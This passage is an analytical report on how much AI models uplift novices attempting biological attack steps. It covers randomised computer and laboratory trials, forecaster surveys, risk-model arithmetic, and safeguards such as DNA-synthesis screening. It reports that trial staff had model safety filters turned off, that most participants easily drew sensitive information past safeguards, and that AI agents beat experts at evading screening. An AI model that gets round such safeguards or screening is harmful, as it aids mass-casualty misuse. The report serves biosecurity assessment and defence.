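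The company acknowledges that the study was not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in practice. With ten people in each group, even seven successes against two would not be significant by the usual standard. The comparison was also meant to measure how much Beam would add to what Kimi K3 already offers, rather than whether AI helps at all. If both models helped a great deal, the difference between them could still be zero.

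Small increases from successive models can also compound into a large one. If each new model raised a conversion rate by 20 per cent over the previous one, five models would multiply the rate by about 2.5, even though each comparison with the latest competitor would show only a small increase. To update a rate based on past plots, analysts need to compare new models with the tools that past plotters had.

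*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) compared how accurately novices solved difficult biology problems on a computer with AI models and with only the internet. The 57 participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Ten without a science background alternated between the two conditions, while 47 with science backgrounds each worked under only one. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

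An increase of that size is possible only where the starting rate is below 24 per cent, so the result applies to tasks that novices usually get wrong. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI did better than the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models working alone often did better than novices using AI. The novices made the results worse by asking poor questions or rejecting correct advice, and they might do better with practice or with a model that needs less direction.

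Recent tests increasingly involve no human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes the biological tests that OpenAI reported in November for its newest models. One measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. In another, a model had to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments. Such tests can reveal a new ability quickly, but analysts can't use the scores as conversion rates, because nobody in the test has to handle equipment or decide whether to trust the model.

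### A randomised trial in the laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran the trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the researchers arranged for the safety filters to be turned off.

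Participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone, without instructions, on tasks that together represent the steps of making a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
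|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, observed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Growing cells, observed | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | – |
| All three core tasks, statistical model | – | – | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, statistical model | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

The statistical model pools results from all five tasks in the trial, which makes better use of the data than analysing the nine successes alone. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. The model gives an 86 per cent probability that AI helps with a typical task. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

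Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because the real rates were much lower, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit, but it does provide evidence against a large one. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference in success rates runs from 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. Mid-2025 models thus appear to have fallen short of the ten-point increase in Righetti's scenario, even on a simplified version of the work.

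If the estimated 1.42-fold uplift in laboratory success applies to everyone except PhDs, the yearly risk in Righetti's model rises from 0.17 to 0.20 per cent. At the upper limit of 2.62, it reaches 0.26 per cent.

The results also show why analysts should be careful about multiplying uplift across stages. Multiplying an uplift of 1.42 across three tasks would give a 2.9-fold increase for the whole sequence, but the model estimates an uplift of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together. Uplift varied between tasks, and some people would have passed a given task with or without help. Each uplift factor, like each conversion rate, has to describe the people who reach that stage.

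### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The small effect has two possible explanations, with different implications for newer models. One is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't easily get from text. If so, better answers from newer models would not help much. Two findings fit this explanation. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

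The other explanation is that the advice was poor. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND analysed the participants' notebooks and conversations (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, November 2026). They looked at one core task that began with choosing components and a method, which could be done entirely on a computer. The original trial recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right components. Many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked.

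| AI group in this task | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to use AI | 77 |
| Requested components | 60 |
| Used the right components | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 41 per cent (12 of 29), about twice the 21 per cent (12 of 56) that the original records implied. If perfect advice had brought all 60 people to that stage with a workable choice, and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12, which is close to the most that better advice on this one choice could achieve. The true gain would probably be smaller, because people who chose correctly despite bad advice may also have been more skilled at the hands-on work.

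Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, and a repeat would probably show more uplift, at least on the work that people can do on a computer.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience because the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. One trial result supports their argument. More than half of the novices without AI grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend on tacit knowledge. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence. Individual skills seem easier to learn than many experts assumed, while combining them remained hard, at least within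 eight weeks.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the computer and laboratory trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The uplift factors of four in the computer trial and 1.4 in the laboratory trial support this, although the trials also differed in their tasks and participants. If this is right, it would be a mistake to apply a single "AI uplift factor" to a whole plot, because the conversion rate could approach its limit at a stage that is mostly reading and planning but hardly change at the next.

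### How forecasters responded to the trial

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people who did not yet know the trial's main result to predict it.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

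The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate estimates. Their error matters for models like Righetti's, which rely on expert judgement for several parameters. However, 17 people and one trial are too few to establish that virologists in general overestimate novices.

The result had little effect on forecasts of an epidemic. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, which may be one reason for the small change.

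Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent succeed with AI and 5 per cent without it. The median forecast of outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the forecast risk. In Righetti's model, the total rises by nearly the same factor, 2.2, if laboratory success rises fivefold for everyone except PhDs and intent stays the same. The forecasters may likewise have reasoned that most of the danger comes from people who need less help.

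The respondents expected 7 per cent to succeed with AI if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent if it were repeated in 2030. These forecasts look low given what Rodriguez and colleagues found about the 2026 models. The respondents may have corrected too far after overestimating AI once. Parry and colleagues themselves note that AI scores on biology tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

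### From a trial to a real attempt

Participants in a trial don't have to hide what they are doing. Active Site also supplied the laboratory and materials, divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Its results are therefore evidence about laboratory success, but not about acquisition or avoiding arrest. An attacker would have to do everything in sequence and in secret, and secrecy made Aum Shinrikyo's technical problems worse.

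Other features of the trial may have made AI look less useful than it would be to a determined attacker. Participants had about 156 hours and could not study at home. They received four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with AI access never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the trial's senior researchers, concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real effects. It recommends running new trials every six months, which would reduce how far the evidence lags behind the models.

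Analysts also have to decide whether to apply a trial's result as a ratio or as a difference. Suppose a new trial found that AI raised success from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. Righetti thinks about 1 per cent of graduates would succeed without AI. Doubling this gives 2 per cent, while adding 6.6 percentage points gives 7.6 per cent. If only the graduates' rate changes, the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.21 per cent in the first case and 0.43 per cent in the second, and the trial would be equally compatible with both.

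His scenario uses a three-month result to add ten percentage points to the success rate of everyone who tries for at least a month. He estimates that only 32 per cent of those people keep going for three months. If AI added ten points for those who continued that long and nothing for those who gave up sooner, the graduates' overall success rate would rise from 1 to about 4 per cent instead of 11. That would lower the risk in the main scenario from 1.4 to about 0.8 per cent. But AI might also keep more people going by helping them past early obstacles, and participants with AI in the trial did start more of the tasks.

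The largest gap in the evidence concerns people with training. In Righetti's model, doubling the laboratory success rate for PhDs alone would raise the yearly risk from 0.17 to 0.29 per cent, while doubling it for graduates alone would raise the risk only to 0.21 per cent. PhDs start from a success rate of 20 per cent, so AI could raise it at most fivefold, but even a modest gain would matter more than the same proportional gain for novices. GovAI's article calls for immediate pilot studies of uplift for experts.

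### Effects on the number of attempts

AI could raise the attack rate by encouraging more people to try, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Analysts have no good measure of this effect, because counts of dangerous requests to chatbots are a poor indicator of intent.

New attempts would vary in how dangerous they are. If AI mainly attracted people who gave up at the first difficulty, the number of attacks would hardly change. Doubling intent in Righetti's model has a large effect because the new plotters are as capable as the old ones.

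Some new CBRN plotters would be people who had otherwise planned to use a bomb. Suppose, as before, that 40 CBRN plots each have a 5 per cent chance of causing mass casualties and 15 conventional plots each have a 20 per cent chance. Together they would lead to five attacks. If AI doubled the chance for CBRN plots and all 15 conventional plotters switched, the 55 plots would lead to 5.5 attacks. CBRN attacks would nearly triple, from 2 to 5.5, while the total would rise by only a tenth. How serious that change is depends on how many people each kind of attack kills.

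### Safeguards and defences

Righetti's scenarios describe the risk before anyone adds new protections. In the model, a protection is a reduction in a conversion rate, and analysts can calculate its effect in the same way as uplift. If an AI company's safeguards deny help to a share s of the people who would misuse it, and the rest get the full uplift u, the conversion rate is multiplied by

s + (1 − s) × u

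Safeguards that stop half of the graduates reduce the elevenfold uplift to sixfold. Stopping 90 per cent reduces it to twofold, and stopping 99 per cent leaves an increase of 10 per cent. The greater the uplift, the more reliable the safeguards have to be. The formula assumes that the people who get around the safeguards are typical. If they are more skilled than the rest, the remaining risk is higher.

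In the computer-based trial, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. This is a reason to doubt that the share stopped by safeguards in 2025 was anywhere near 90 per cent. It is not a direct estimate of s, because the participants were answering test questions and did not have to reveal any harmful purpose.

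Protection at another stage can make up for imperfect safeguards. The experts in the 2025 survey considered requiring the leading AI models to be proprietary and protected against users who try to trick them into giving forbidden answers, and requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the two measures together brought the forecast risk close to its baseline, whether AI enabled 10 per cent or 50 per cent of non-experts to make a virus.

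In the main scenario of Righetti's model, AI assistance multiplies the risk by about eight. Safeguards that stopped four in five people from getting any of the benefit would reduce the risk to 2.4 times the baseline, and screening would then have to stop 58 per cent of the remaining attacks to bring it back to the baseline. Neither measure has to be close to perfect, provided that people who get past one are no more likely than others to get past the other. That is a strong assumption, since skill and patience help with both.

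Screening may also weaken as AI improves. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents have outperformed the median expert on a test of evading screening. If the same tool raises two conversion rates, an analyst who treats the rate of getting past screening as fixed will underestimate the tool's effect. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, proposes using AI to improve screening and licensing sensitive laboratory equipment.

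Faster police work would not necessarily cancel out faster plotting. In the earlier example of competing outcomes, 2 per cent of plots advanced each month, the plotters abandoned 5 per cent and the police stopped 3 per cent, for a conversion rate of 20 per cent. If AI doubled the speed of both the plotters and the police, the rate would rise to 4/(4 + 5 + 6), or 27 per cent, because plotters would have less time to give up. To bring the rate back to 20 per cent, the police would have to work more than three times as fast as they did without AI.

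Defences at the last stage work against every kind of attacker. Halving the chance that a release becomes an epidemic halves the total risk, whether the attacker is a PhD or a novice and whether or not AI helped. The Belfer Center recommends combining hospital, laboratory and wastewater data to detect outbreaks sooner. Earlier detection could also reduce deaths in an epidemic that does take hold. It would help against natural outbreaks too, so a government could justify the cost without first settling how much AI helps attackers.
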